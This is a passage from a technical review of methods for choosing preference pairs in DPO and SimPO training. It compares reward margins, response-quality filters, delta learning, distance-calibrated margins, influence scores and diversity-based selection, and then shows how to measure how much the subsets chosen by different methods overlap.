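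Even for the right model, the size of the gradient depends on both the weight and how strongly the margin responds to a change in the model's parameters. The second factor differs from pair to pair, and it is missing from the argument. A large gradient is also not necessarily helpful, since a wrong label produces a large gradient in the wrong direction. Deng and colleagues found that training on the most negative implicit margins gave much worse models than training on random pairs, whereas Qi and colleagues report that their subsets usually beat random ones. Deng and colleagues' scoring model had been trained on only 2,000 pairs of the dataset it was scoring, while Qi and colleagues' had been through full preference training on other data.

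### Three pairs under six rules

The table applies each rule to the margins that Huang and colleagues published for the Tabasco, game and Zulu pairs, and shows how much the choice of rule matters. BeeS again uses an upper bound of 8. The comparison is only illustrative, because BeeS and the small-gap rule would compute the implicit margin with different models and with DPO's reward instead of SimPO's.

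| Rule | Tabasco | Game | Zulu | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest explicit margin | 6.9 | 0.7 | 6.2 | Tabasco |
| Smallest absolute implicit margin | 6.3 | 0.8 | 5.5 | Game |
| Largest $M_+$ | 0.6 | 1.5 | 11.7 | Zulu |
| Largest $M_{AP}$ | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.7 | Zulu |
| Largest BeeS score | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0 | Tabasco |
| Smallest signed implicit margin | 6.3 | −0.8 | −5.5 | Zulu |

Three of the six rules, including $M_{AP}$, rank the mislabelled Zulu pair first. The correction for noise in $M_{AP}$ lowers that pair's score, but not below the scores of the other two pairs, which are correctly labelled or harmless. All three pairs score below the dataset's average on $M_{AP}$, so a strict budget would probably exclude them all. Only BeeS ranks the Zulu pair last, and it gives its highest score to the Tabasco pair, which by Huang and colleagues' reasoning the model has nothing left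 to learn from.

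## Scoring pairs by response quality, by distance and by effect on training

A margin measures the difference between two responses' reward scores, not how good either response is. A pair with scores of 9 and 8 has the same margin as a pair with scores of 3 and 2, although training on the second pair makes a poor response more probable. The margin also doesn't show how else the responses differ, such as in length or tone, or whether learning from the pair would help with other prompts. Researchers have designed metrics for each of these properties.

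### Response quality

In *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024) argued that a bad chosen response does more harm than a good rejected one. The probabilities of all responses to a prompt add up to one, so making a bad response more probable makes better ones less probable. When a good response becomes less probable, the model can still write many other good ones.

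Their method, filtered DPO, therefore checks only the chosen response. Before each pass through the data, the target model writes a new response $y$ to every prompt, and a reward model scores it alongside the chosen response. A pair stays in the dataset only if

$$r(x,y_w) \ge r(x,y), \qquad y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x).$$

The filter applies a higher standard as the model improves, and it never restores a dropped pair. It requires one generated response and two reward scores per pair on every pass, plus training the reward model.

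Comparing a pair's chosen response with a single generated response is a noisy test of its quality. In one of the test datasets, the chosen response was the better of two that the same model had written. A third response from that model has a one in three chance of being the best of the three, so even a perfect reward model would drop a third of these pairs on the first pass. Where the chosen response was the best of 16, the chance is only 1 in 17. The filter therefore removes more of the weaker data on average, but whether many individual pairs are kept depends on chance. Morimura and colleagues tried dropping a pair only when the new response scored higher by a clear margin, but this generally made the results worse.

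Filtered DPO on a half-and-half mixture of these two datasets performed about as well as ordinary DPO on the best-of-16 data alone, using a model with 1.4 billion parameters. On Anthropic-HH prompts, where the model had generated three quarters of the responses, filtering raised the win rate against the starting model from 54 to 63 per cent for helpfulness and from 89 to 94 per cent for harmlessness, with GPT-4o as judge. The largest model in these tests had only 2.8 billion parameters.

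Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, examined the same asymmetry by varying the quality of the two responses separately. They also derived the model that DPO produces from a given dataset. Let $\pi_w(y \mid x)$ be the frequency of a response among the chosen ones and $\pi_l(y \mid x)$ its frequency among the rejected ones. If the two are independent, pairs that prefer $a$ to $b$ occur in proportion to $\pi_w(a)\pi_l(b)$, and pairs that prefer $b$ to $a$ in proportion to $\pi_w(b)\pi_l(a)$. The loss is lowest when the model's odds match the ratio of these two numbers. The implicit reward of each response must then equal $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ plus a constant, which gives

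$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that is twice as common among the chosen as among the rejected gets $2^{10}$, or about a thousand, times its original weight. Halving $\pi_l$ has the same effect as doubling $\pi_w$, so the formula doesn't show that chosen responses matter more than rejected ones. Pan and colleagues conclude from it that the chosen responses limit how good the model can become, but only their experiments can support that conclusion.

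In one experiment, Tülu-3-8B-SFT was trained on UltraFeedback prompts, each with five responses that a reward model had ranked from best to worst. When the best response was the chosen one, using the second-best instead of the worst as the rejected one lowered the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 only from 36.5 to 33.6 per cent. When the worst response was the rejected one, using the best instead of the second-worst as the chosen one raised the win rate from 25.8 to 36.5 per cent.

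Improving the chosen response also widens the gap, so these runs don't fully separate the two effects. Further runs on UltraFeedback separate them better. The first two columns below give the difference in average reward points between two training sets, and the last gives the difference in win rate.

| Comparison | Chosen response's reward | Gap between responses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better chosen responses, large gap | +2.2 | +0.1 | +8.7 |
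| Better chosen responses, small gap | +3.0 | −0.2 | +7.1 |
| Wider gap, same better chosen responses | 0 | +1.6 | +1.4 |
| Wider gap, same slightly weaker chosen responses | 0 | +3.2 | +0.8 |

Each additional reward point of chosen quality added two to four points of win rate, while each additional point of gap added less than one. Pan and colleagues also report gains of 3.0 to 4.6 points from a wider gap, but the chosen responses in those comparisons also differed by 0.6 to 1.4 reward points, which probably explains much of the gain.

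These results suggest ranking pairs by $r(x,y_w)$, which takes one reward-model pass per pair. However, this would rank overrated chosen responses highly, such as the wrong answer in the *Zulu Dawn* pair, which has a reward of 11.2. Also, if a reward model has learned only from comparisons, its scores have no fixed zero across prompts, so ranking by raw reward may partly favour certain prompts over others. Filtered DPO avoids this second problem because it compares two responses to the same prompt.

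Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, combine high quality with a small gap. For a prompt whose $n$ responses have scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, they compute the mean and variance

$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i - \mu)^2.$$

One selection rule discards the third of prompts whose response scores have the highest variance, then keeps the half of the rest with the higher mean score, which leaves 33 per cent of the data. With two responses per prompt, the variance is the square of half the margin, so the rule favours pairs with small explicit margins. Deng and colleagues avoid such pairs because their labels are less reliable, but a wrong label does less damage when both responses are good.

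The scores can come from a judge, a reward model or a comparison with a reference answer. In most of their experiments, Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o write a reference answer and scored each response by its similarity to that answer. They estimate that this costs about half a cent per sample, compared with 67 cents for human annotation. But a good answer scores badly if it differs from GPT-4o's. The table gives AlpacaEval win rates for Llama-3-8B trained on UltraFeedback.

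| Training data | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Random third | 13.5 | 4.9 |
| High variance | 8.6 | 4.2 |
| Low variance, low mean | 11.6 | 5.2 |
| Low variance, high mean | 17.7 | 25.2 |
| Everything | 18.2 | 17.5 |

With SimPO, the selected third easily beat the full dataset. But the other thirds barely improved on the untrained model, which suggests that SimPO was close to failing on subsets of this size and that the comparison exaggerates the benefit of selection. Selecting by mean alone gave 4.8 and by variance alone 6.3. With DPO, which trained properly on every subset, the selected third beat a random third by four points and roughly matched the full dataset. For Mistral-7B with DPO, the selected third did no better than a random third.

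The win rate also depends on which scores are used to select pairs. With SimPO, selecting by ArmoRM's scores led to a win rate of 27.6 per cent, while selecting by GPT-4's judge scores led to 16.3 per cent, slightly below the rate for the full dataset. Lee and colleagues say they repeated the SimPO runs with three random seeds, but the results they give closely match their DPO figures, so it is unclear how much the SimPO gain varies between runs.

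Comparing the scores with existing labels can also expose errors in the labels. One UltraFeedback prompt asks for a short answer naming who sings "Jim Dandy to the Rescue" in the film *Overboard*. GPT-4 gave 2.75 to a response containing only the correct answer, LaVern Baker, and 3.25 to one that named Cher and continued with an unrelated question. Scoring by similarity to the reference gave the correct response 1.0 and the other 0.22.

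### When weak responses are enough

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, which matched the official Tülu 3 model using responses from small models, gives several reasons to doubt that the quality of the chosen response decides how useful a pair is for training. One of its experiments used only UltraFeedback responses from models weaker than Llama 3. Imitating the chosen responses lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, but DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

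Pan and colleagues found the opposite in one experiment, where the rejected responses came from the target model as it trained. DPO gave almost the same result as imitation, with win rates of 37.6 and 35.8 per cent. Lowering the probability of a model's own typical responses has almost no effect on average, because probabilities must add up to one and the updates cancel out. Only the updates that raise the probability of the chosen responses remain. When the rejected responses come from a weaker model, the updates that lower their probability don't cancel out, and the model can learn from the difference between the chosen and rejected responses.

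In an artificial example that isolates the effect, a small Llama model initially wrote an average of 5.9 bold headings per response. After learning to imitate responses with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two, it wrote 81. DPO with the preference reversed gave 1.1, and DPO on pairs with three headings on both sides gave 6.1. Such pairs give a direction for improvement but don't specify how far the model should move in that direction.

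The heading experiment also shows a limit of the theory in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*. Pan and colleagues prove that DPO leaves the probability of a response unchanged if that response never appears in the data. No training example had 81 headings, so by their result training would not change the probability of a response with that many. But their proof treats each response separately, whereas a language model generalises from one response to another.

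*Delta Learning* tested how large the contrast must be by training models on 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen models, with the larger model's response always the chosen one. GPT-4o scored the responses from 1 to 5. The trained models improved as the average score gap grew to about 0.55 points, but wider gaps brought no further gain. Raising the quality of the chosen responses helped until they reached the trained model's own level, and made little difference beyond it.

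This may reconcile the two sets of results, since both teams trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT. Many UltraFeedback responses come from older models, so Pan and colleagues' weaker chosen responses were probably below Tülu's level, the range in which both teams found that quality matters. The teams also measured different things. AlpacaEval uses a judge to rate open-ended answers, while most of the 11 benchmarks in the delta learning experiments have answers that a program can check.

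Two of the 21 datasets made the model worse than it was before training. They paired responses from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with responses from its 32- and 14-billion-parameter versions, so both responses in each pair were much stronger than anything Tülu would write. DPO lowered the probability of both responses, which it can do as long as it lowers the rejected one more. The researchers suspect that the model was unlearning good behaviour. Lee and colleagues' rule selects pairs with this combination of high quality and a small gap. It may be safe on UltraFeedback, where few responses are much better than an 8-billion-parameter model's, but harmful on newer data.

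A theorem about a simple classifier suggests why a weak teacher can help a stronger student. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ measure how closely the parameters of the student and of the teachers behind the chosen and rejected labels align with the ideal parameters, with 1 being perfect. With enough dimensions and a suitable length of training, the student improves if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0 \times (\text{overlap of errors}).$$

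For a student at 0.8 and teachers at 0.5 and 0.3, the left side is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072. The overlap measures how much the difference between the teachers' errors points in the same direction as the student's errors. When the errors are unrelated and there are many dimensions, the overlap is close to zero, so the student improves even though both teachers are worse than it is. Language models trained on similar text probably share many errors, so assuming unrelated errors is less safe for them.

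Delta learning can also work when a strong judge disagrees with some of the labels. GPT-4o agreed with the rule "the larger model is better" on 80.5 per cent of the pairs from the best small-model dataset. Training on GPT-4o's labels, which changed about a fifth of the pairs, gave an average score of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the size rule.

### Distance between the responses

Two responses can differ in ways that have nothing to do with quality. If the chosen responses contain more emojis, the model may learn to use emojis. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, count such differences in style or tone as noise, along with differences in the wrong direction, such as a chosen response that is less correct than the rejected one. Their metric, the distance-calibrated reward margin, compares the reward margin with the total difference between the responses:

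$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big) - 0.5}{e + p + 1}.$$

Here $e$ is the edit distance, the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other. $p$ is the absolute difference between the reference model's total log-probabilities for the two responses. With a reward margin of 0.04, the numerator is 0.01. If $e$ is 100 and $p$ is 20, the score is 0.01/121, about five times the score of a pair with the same margin but with $e$ at 500 and $p$ at 100.

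The formula treats the reward margin as the useful difference between two responses and penalises all distance between them as noise, so rewording a sentence without changing its meaning lowers the score. The score also depends on the scale of the rewards. Huang and Goyal use ArmoRM scores with average margins of a few hundredths, and at that size the numerator rises almost in proportion to the margin. The Tabasco and *Zulu Dawn* pairs have margins of 6.9 and 6.2 on the scale that Huang and colleagues published. The numerator would be almost exactly 0.5 for both, so distance alone would decide the ranking.

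DCRM can also form new pairs from existing responses. Huang and Goyal compute DCRM for every possible pair and keep the one with the highest value, whereas Meng and colleagues paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. Huang and Goyal's method gives a slightly smaller reward margin, but the two responses are more alike. It requires a reward score and a reference-model pass for each response, but no new text.

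For Llama-3.2-1B, re-pairing the model's own responses raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 22.8 to 24.8 per cent, and re-pairing responses from Mistral-7B raised it from 19.4 to 21.7. Re-pairing Llama-2-7B's own responses made almost no difference. Huang and Goyal suggest that these responses were already so similar that re-pairing could improve little. Gains of two points are close to the benchmark's sampling error, although most of the results are in the same direction.

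In the Llama-2 experiment, re-pairing with the reward margin left out of the formula reduced the win rate from 22.4 to 14.8, because the closest pairs often have no useful differences. Leaving out the edit distance raised the win rate to 24.0 but lowered the Arena-Hard score, and leaving out $p$ changed little. Across many training sets, average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the trained model's improvement, compared with 0.43 for the reward margin alone. Part of this correlation may be due to where the responses came from, since a model's own responses tend to be both close together and good for training it.

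Huang and Goyal also checked whether re-pairing removes noise. They used GPT-4o-mini to list the three most prominent differences between the responses in each of 200 pairs, then calculated the share of differences that were relevant and favoured the chosen response. Re-pairing raised this share by at most three percentage points, and in one case lowered it slightly. The metric may therefore work partly for a reason other than the one that motivated it.

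The same experiments show a limit of delta learning. Labelling Gemma-2-9B's response as better than Mistral-7B's on every prompt lowered Llama-3.2-1B's AlpacaEval win rate from 14.2 to 10.3 per cent, though its Arena-Hard score rose. When a reward model labelled the same pairs, the win rate rose to 20.0 per cent. The two models' responses differed consistently in style, including in their use of emojis. The successful delta learning pairs came from models of the same family, which probably differ less in style.

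Diwan, Ergen and colleagues (2025), in *Clear Preferences Leave Traces*, select for a large difference in the reference model's probabilities, which DCRM penalises. They keep a pair if

$$\left|\frac{\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}{|y_l|}\right| \ge \delta,$$

whichever response the model favours. The method needs no reward model, only one reference-model pass for each response. On UltraFeedback, pairs above a higher threshold also had larger differences in GPT-4's scores, so a large gap is some evidence of a clear difference in quality.

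Apart from the factor $\beta$, the left side is the size of the SimPO implicit margin before training. The larger it is, the lower the pair's alignment potential, as defined by Huang and colleagues. The conflict with DCRM is less direct, because DCRM uses total log-probabilities and Diwan and colleagues use averages per token. If one response has 100 tokens and the other 300, and every token has a log-probability of −1, the totals differ by 200 but the averages are equal.

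Diwan and colleagues tested their filter on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions whose answers GPT-4 grades out of ten. With the best thresholds, one Llama model trained on 31 per cent of the pairs scored 0.40 points higher than when trained on all of them, and another Llama model gained 0.14 points. Mistral-7B gained 0.17 points with 70 per cent of the pairs and almost nothing with stricter thresholds. The comparison did not include a random subset of the same size, so some of the gain may come from training on less data.

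### Influence as a product of gradients

A more direct approach scores each pair by how training on it would change the model's performance on other pairs. Computing this effect exactly requires training the model with and without each pair, which is impractical for thousands of pairs. An influence score estimates the effect from gradients.

Let $L_{\text{val}}$ be the average loss on a validation set, meaning pairs set aside from training. One training step of size $\eta$ on a pair $d$ with loss $\ell(\theta; d)$ moves the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta \nabla \ell(\theta; d)$. For a small step, the validation loss becomes

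$$L_{\text{val}}\big(\theta - \eta \nabla \ell(\theta; d)\big) \approx L_{\text{val}}(\theta) - \eta\, \nabla L_{\text{val}}(\theta) \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta; d).$$

The influence score is the dot product of the two gradients, and the validation loss falls in proportion to it. The classical version also corrects for the curvature of the loss, but *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) omits this correction because it takes too much compute for a language model.

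For DPO, let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, and $m$ the implicit margin. The gradient of the loss on one pair is $-\beta\,\sigma(-m)(g_w - g_l)$, so

$$\text{IF}(d) = \beta\, \sigma(-m)\; G_{\text{val}} \cdot (g_w - g_l), \qquad G_{\text{val}} = \frac{\beta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma(-m_i)\big(g_w^{(i)} - g_l^{(i)}\big).$$

The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the weight that Qi and colleagues used to argue for small gaps. The dot product also accounts for the gradient's direction, which their argument left out. For example, in a model with two parameters where $\beta = 0.1$, $m = 0$ and $G_{\text{val}} = (1, 0)$, a pair with $g_w - g_l = (3, 4)$ scores 0.05 × 3 = 0.15. A pair with $g_w - g_l = (0, 5)$ has an equally large gradient but scores zero, because learning from it does not help on the validation pairs. Reversing the label of the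 first pair changes its score to −0.15.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the pairs with the highest scores are the most useful. They used 5,000 training pairs, 3,000 validation pairs and 300 test pairs from UltraFeedback, and two models with about a billion parameters or fewer. They scored the training pairs at several points during DPO, divided them into thirds and continued training on each third separately.

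Training on the lowest third raised the test loss and pushed the average test margin below zero, as expected if many of these labels were wrong. Training on the middle third steadily improved both measures. Training on the highest third kept increasing the average margin, but the test loss fell at first and then rose. This can happen when a few margins become very large while many others shrink. If ten pairs each have a margin of 1, their average loss is 0.31. If one margin rises to 20 and the other nine fall to 0, the average margin doubles to 2, but the average loss also doubles, to 0.62.

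Zhang and colleagues therefore keep only the middle band. They attribute the failure of the highest third to noise in the validation set. Fallible annotators labelled that set too, so the pairs that fit it best may fit its labelling errors. Another possible explanation is that an influence score predicts the effect of one small step, while many steps on the same narrow set of pairs take the model far from the point where the prediction holds. If so, high-scoring pairs might still be useful in a mixture or with early stopping, which the division into thirds doesn't test.

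Exact scores are too slow for ordinary use. With 5,000 pairs and Llama-3.2-1B, they took 9 hours and 58 minutes on one H100 processor, because every pair needs its own gradient. Zhang and colleagues replace them with two quantities that need only the responses' probabilities. The first, LossDiff, compares the current model with an auxiliary model trained on the validation set:

$$\text{LossDiff}(d) = \ell(\theta; d) - \ell(\theta_{\text{val}}; d).$$

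If the auxiliary model is one small gradient descent step on the validation loss from the current model, then $\theta_{\text{val}} = \theta - \eta \nabla L_{\text{val}}(\theta)$, and the same approximation as before gives $\text{LossDiff}(d) \approx \eta\,\text{IF}(d)$. Training on the validation pairs then lowers the loss on $d$ by about as much as training on $d$ would lower the validation loss. In practice the auxiliary model is trained for many steps, so the two scores agree less closely, with a correlation of 0.77 for the smaller Qwen model.

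The other quantity is the current model's implicit margin, or IRM, which had a correlation of 0.67 with influence for Llama. The correlation is positive even though a larger margin reduces the weight $\sigma(-m)$, probably because pairs the model has learned to order correctly tend to have gradients that point the same way as those of the validation pairs, while pairs with negative margins are often mislabelled or unusual.

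The combined rule, LossDiff-IRM, keeps a pair only if both numbers fall within their middle ranges. In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues set aside 20 per cent of the data for validation and trained the target model briefly on the rest. They then trained the auxiliary model, scored the pairs and retrained the target model on those that passed. Scoring the 5,000 pairs for Llama took 4 minutes and 59 seconds, excluding the time to train the auxiliary model, so the full saving is smaller than the factor of 120 implied by these times.

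In the one direct test after training, LossDiff-IRM did almost as well as the exact scores it approximates. With Pythia-410M, the AlpacaEval win rate over the starting model was 85.2 per cent with LossDiff-IRM, 86.2 with exact scores and 73.5 with the full dataset. When the researchers reversed 10 to 40 per cent of the validation labels, results declined but often stayed above those of full-data training. The main practical difficulty is setting cut-offs to suit each model. For Llama-3.1-8B, results first improved and then worsened as the cut-offs removed more data.

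### Selectors fitted to the target model

An influence score depends on the current model's parameters, so the same pair can score differently for another model. Two methods from 2026 use this dependence without a validation set, but they measure different properties of the target model.

*Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DOTA, a method for online training, in which the target model writes new responses as it learns. A reward model then labels them. DOTA selects prompts before generating responses, because generation takes much of the computation and filtering finished pairs would save too little. It groups the prompts into clusters and generates responses for a few prompts from each. It then draws more prompts from the clusters whose pairs score highest, while still occasionally sampling clusters it has rarely used.

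The score, called preference perplexity, needs only the target model:

$$\text{PFP} = \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x).$$

PFP is high when the model finds the rejected response more probable than the chosen one. The paper's argument for PFP starts from the DPO gradient. DOTA resets the reference model to the current target model at the start of each round, so the implicit margin $m$ stays near zero and the weight $\sigma(-m)$ near one half. The rest of the gradient is proportional to the gradient of PFP. The paper then treats PFP as a measure of that gradient's size, but this doesn't follow, because a quantity can be large while its gradient is small. Right after a reset, every pair has the same DPO loss, $\log 2$, whatever its PFP.

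PFP is still a plausible sign that the model has something to learn, but it has two predictable biases. It uses total log-probabilities, so it favours pairs with a long chosen response and a short rejected one. It also favours pairs in which the reward model is wrong and the target model is right. PFP would probably rank the *Zulu Dawn* pair near the top, whereas LossDiff-IRM drops pairs with extremely negative margins. Even so, DOTA used a third of the computation to reach about the same accuracy as training on all the prompts, across 13 downstream tasks and three models with up to 8 billion parameters.

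*DOG-DPO* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness of every metric that scores pairs one at a time. Near-duplicates get similar scores, so a budget can fill up with pairs that all teach the same thing. DOG-DPO runs both responses through the model that is about to be trained and subtracts their internal representations:

$$z = h(x, y_w) - h(x, y_l).$$

It converts $z$ into a set of features and looks for a subset of pairs whose features are both large and varied. For two pairs with feature sizes $q_1$ and $q_2$ and similarity $K$ between 0 and 1, the quantity to maximise is essentially the logarithm of

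$$q_1^2\, q_2^2\, (1 - K^2).$$

Suppose the first pair has size 1. Adding a second pair of size 1 with a similarity of 0.9 to the first gives a score of 0.19. Adding one half that size with no similarity gives 0.25, so DOG-DPO selects the smaller but more novel pair. For larger subsets, the method uses a determinant as the score and adds pairs one by one.

DOG-DPO selected 30,000 of 259,000 safety pairs (11.6 per cent) from five datasets, and training on them recovered most of the safety gains of training on the full collection. It selected pairs 15 to 35 times faster than the compared methods that first need a full training run. However, its features are mostly squares of the components of $z$. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses changes the sign of $z$ but not these squares, so a mislabelled pair has almost the same features as a correctly labelled one.

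## Comparing the subsets that different metrics select

Two metrics can be justified by opposing arguments and still select mostly the same pairs. You can check this before any training by counting the pairs they have in common, which requires only the scores. If two subsets are nearly identical, training a model on each would waste a run.

The comparison is fair only if every metric selects the same number of pairs, because larger subsets overlap more even when the metrics are unrelated. Rules with cut-offs, such as LossDiff-IRM or filtered DPO, don't fix this number, so one has to adjust the cut-offs until the sizes match. A random subset of the same size also belongs in the comparison, because it shows how much overlap arises by chance and what the dataset looks like without selection. Huang and colleagues included one when they kept 40 per cent of the pairs under each metric, as did Deng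 and colleagues when they kept 2,000 pairs under each of their strategies.

### Shared pairs and the chance level

Two measures are common. For subsets $A$ and $B$, the overlap coefficient and the Jaccard index are

$$O = \frac{|A \cap B|}{\min(|A|, |B|)}, \qquad J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The overlap coefficient divides the number of shared pairs by the size of the smaller subset, while the Jaccard index divides it by the number of distinct pairs across both subsets. Both range from 0 to 1. The overlap coefficient is 1 whenever one subset contains the other, but the Jaccard index is 1 only if the two are identical.

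The overlap coefficient and the Jaccard index are hard to interpret without their chance levels. Suppose two unrelated metrics select subsets $A$ and $B$, each containing a share $f$ of the $N$ pairs. A pair in $A$ then has a probability $f$ of being in $B$, so the subsets share $f^2N$ pairs on average. Dividing by the subset size $fN$ gives a chance level of $f$ for the overlap coefficient. Dividing by the average size of the union, $2fN - f^2N$, gives a chance level of $f/(2-f)$ for the Jaccard index.

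If two metrics each keep the top 40 per cent of a dataset of 60,000 pairs, each selects 24,000 pairs. If the two subsets share 12,000 pairs, the overlap coefficient is 12,000/24,000 = 0.50 and the Jaccard index is 12,000/36,000 = 0.33. This is only modestly more agreement than chance, since unrelated metrics would share 9,600 pairs on average, for values of 0.40 and 0.25.

The excess of 2,400 pairs is no accident, since the count for unrelated metrics has a standard deviation of only about 59. It is still small. One can express it as a share of the largest possible excess:

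$$\frac{O - f}{1 - f} = \frac{0.50 - 0.40}{1 - 0.40} = 0.17.$$

When the subsets are the same size, this chance-corrected overlap equals Cohen's kappa, which HelpSteer2 used to measure agreement between human raters. Kappa makes results easier to compare when the fraction of pairs kept varies. An overlap of 0.50 gives a kappa of 0.17 when each metric keeps 40 per cent of the pairs, but 0.44 when each keeps 10 per cent.

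If the subsets differ in size, the overlap coefficient expected by chance equals the larger subset's share of the data. For example, a subset containing 10 per cent of the data will, on average, have 60 per cent of its pairs in common with an unrelated subset containing 60 per cent. This chance level is easy to overlook when one selection rule is much stricter than the other.

### Rank correlation

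Spearman's rank correlation compares two metrics over the whole dataset instead of at one cut-off, so it doesn't depend on the budget. It is 1 if the metrics put the pairs in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. It is useful alongside the overlap but can't replace it.

The same correlation between two metrics leads to different overlaps at different selection budgets. If two scores follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5, their top halves share 67 per cent of their pairs, but their top tenths share only 32 per cent. Most selection happens at the top of the ranking, where moderately correlated metrics can select mostly different pairs.

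How a rule uses a score also matters. BeeS favours large positive implicit margins, while Qi and colleagues keep the smallest signed margins. If both rules used only the same model's margins, their scores would be perfectly correlated, but they would select no pairs in common at any budget below half the dataset. The sign of a score should therefore be reversed when a rule keeps low values. Rank correlation doesn't suit rules that keep a middle band of scores, such as LossDiff-IRM, so only the overlap is informative for them.

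One can sometimes predict the overlap from a metric's formula, as with the alignment potential $M_{AP}$ and its weight $\alpha$ on the implicit margin. If the two margins are uncorrelated, the correlation of $M_{AP}$ with the explicit margin is $1/\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$, and its correlation with the negated implicit margin, which ranks small margins highest, is $\alpha/\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$. At the weight of 2.5 that Huang and colleagues used for their ArmoRM datasets, these correlations are 0.37 and 0.93. For bell-shaped margins and a budget of 40 per cent, $M_{AP}$ would share roughly 85 per cent of its pairs with the subset chosen for small implicit margins and about 55 per cent with the subset chosen for large explicit margins, compared with 40 per cent by chance. So when $M_{AP}$ beats the implicit margin at this weight, perhaps a sixth of the training pairs account for the difference.

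### Explicit and implicit margins in practice

Deng and colleagues found almost no correlation between implicit and explicit margins, and this holds even at the extremes. On UltraFeedback, some pairs with large positive implicit margins have strongly negative explicit margins, and vice versa. Small subsets selected by the two margins therefore probably have almost no pairs in common. If the margins are unrelated, two selections of 2,000 pairs from about 60,000 would share about 67 on average.

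Implicit margins from the two small Llama models are strongly correlated, so the choice between them should change the subset much less. But both models come from the same family, so the correlation doesn't show that a Qwen or Mistral model would select the same pairs.

A pair's explicit margin can depend heavily on which reward model scores it. In another comparison, a reward model had scored several responses per prompt, and the highest-scoring response was paired with the lowest-scoring one. Deng and colleagues rescored these pairs with a second reward model that performs about as well on RewardBench, a public test of reward models. Some pairs that had the largest available margin under the first model were ambiguous under the second.

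Explicit margins differ between reward models partly because of the selection effect behind parameter inflation, in which the largest margins are partly due to errors. A second model makes different errors, so its margin on the same pair will usually be smaller, even if it is equally accurate. Whatever the cause, "top 40 per cent by explicit margin" describes a different subset for each reward model, so a comparison of metrics should include two reward models for the explicit margin. The overlap between their subsets shows how much of the disagreement with other metrics comes from the choice of model.

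### How closely LossDiff-IRM matches influence

Zhang and colleagues used the overlap coefficient to test whether LossDiff-IRM selects the same pairs as the exact influence scores it approximates. They computed LossDiff-IRM and the exact scores at several points during DPO training on their 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs.

| Compared with the influence-based set | Qwen, epoch 1 | Qwen, epoch 5 | Llama, epoch 1 | Llama, epoch 5 |
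|---|---|---|---|---|
| LossDiff alone | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Implicit margin alone | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| LossDiff-IRM | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.67 |

After the second epoch, LossDiff-IRM was at 0.73 for Qwen and 0.70 for Llama. It is always closer to influence than LossDiff or IRM alone.

How closely the sets agree in absolute terms depends on the share of pairs in each, which Zhang and colleagues do not report with these figures. Elsewhere in the same analysis they divide the 5,000 pairs into thirds, and in a variant they use the middle 60 per cent. If the influence-based set held a third of the pairs, the overlap expected by chance would be 0.33, and overlaps of 0.70 to 0.78 would cover 55 to 67 per cent of the distance from chance to perfect agreement. If it held 60 per cent, the same overlaps would cover only 25 to 45 per cent. LossDiff-IRM kept 52 to 64 per cent of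 the data in the main training runs, and at 64 per cent the overlaps would cover 17 to 39 per cent.

One entry in the table is weak evidence for the higher chance level. By the fifth epoch, the Llama model's implicit margin had almost no linear correlation with influence (0.06), yet the two sets still overlapped by 0.55, about what unrelated rules would produce if each kept a little over half the data. This isn't proof, because two middle bands can coincide for other reasons, such as unusual pairs getting extreme values on both scores.

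The way the overlap coefficient is calculated also favours the combined rule. LossDiff-IRM keeps only pairs that pass both filters, so its set may well be smaller than the influence-based one. If it is, the coefficient measures the share of LossDiff-IRM's pairs that influence also selects, and does not count the influence-selected pairs that LossDiff-IRM drops. For example, if LossDiff-IRM selected 40 per cent of the data and influence selected 60 per cent, an overlap coefficient of 0.78 would mean that LossDiff-IRM finds only 52 per cent of the influence-based set, and the Jaccard index would be 0.45.

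For three of the five models trained with DPO, LossDiff and the implicit margin each kept 80 per cent of the training pairs when used alone, and the combined rule kept 64 per cent. Two independent filters would also leave 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent. If these are real counts and not nominal settings, the two scores discard pairs almost independently of each other. This fits the argument that their errors can offset one another, but it is odd for two scores that are both supposed to track influence.

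### The same metric on different target models

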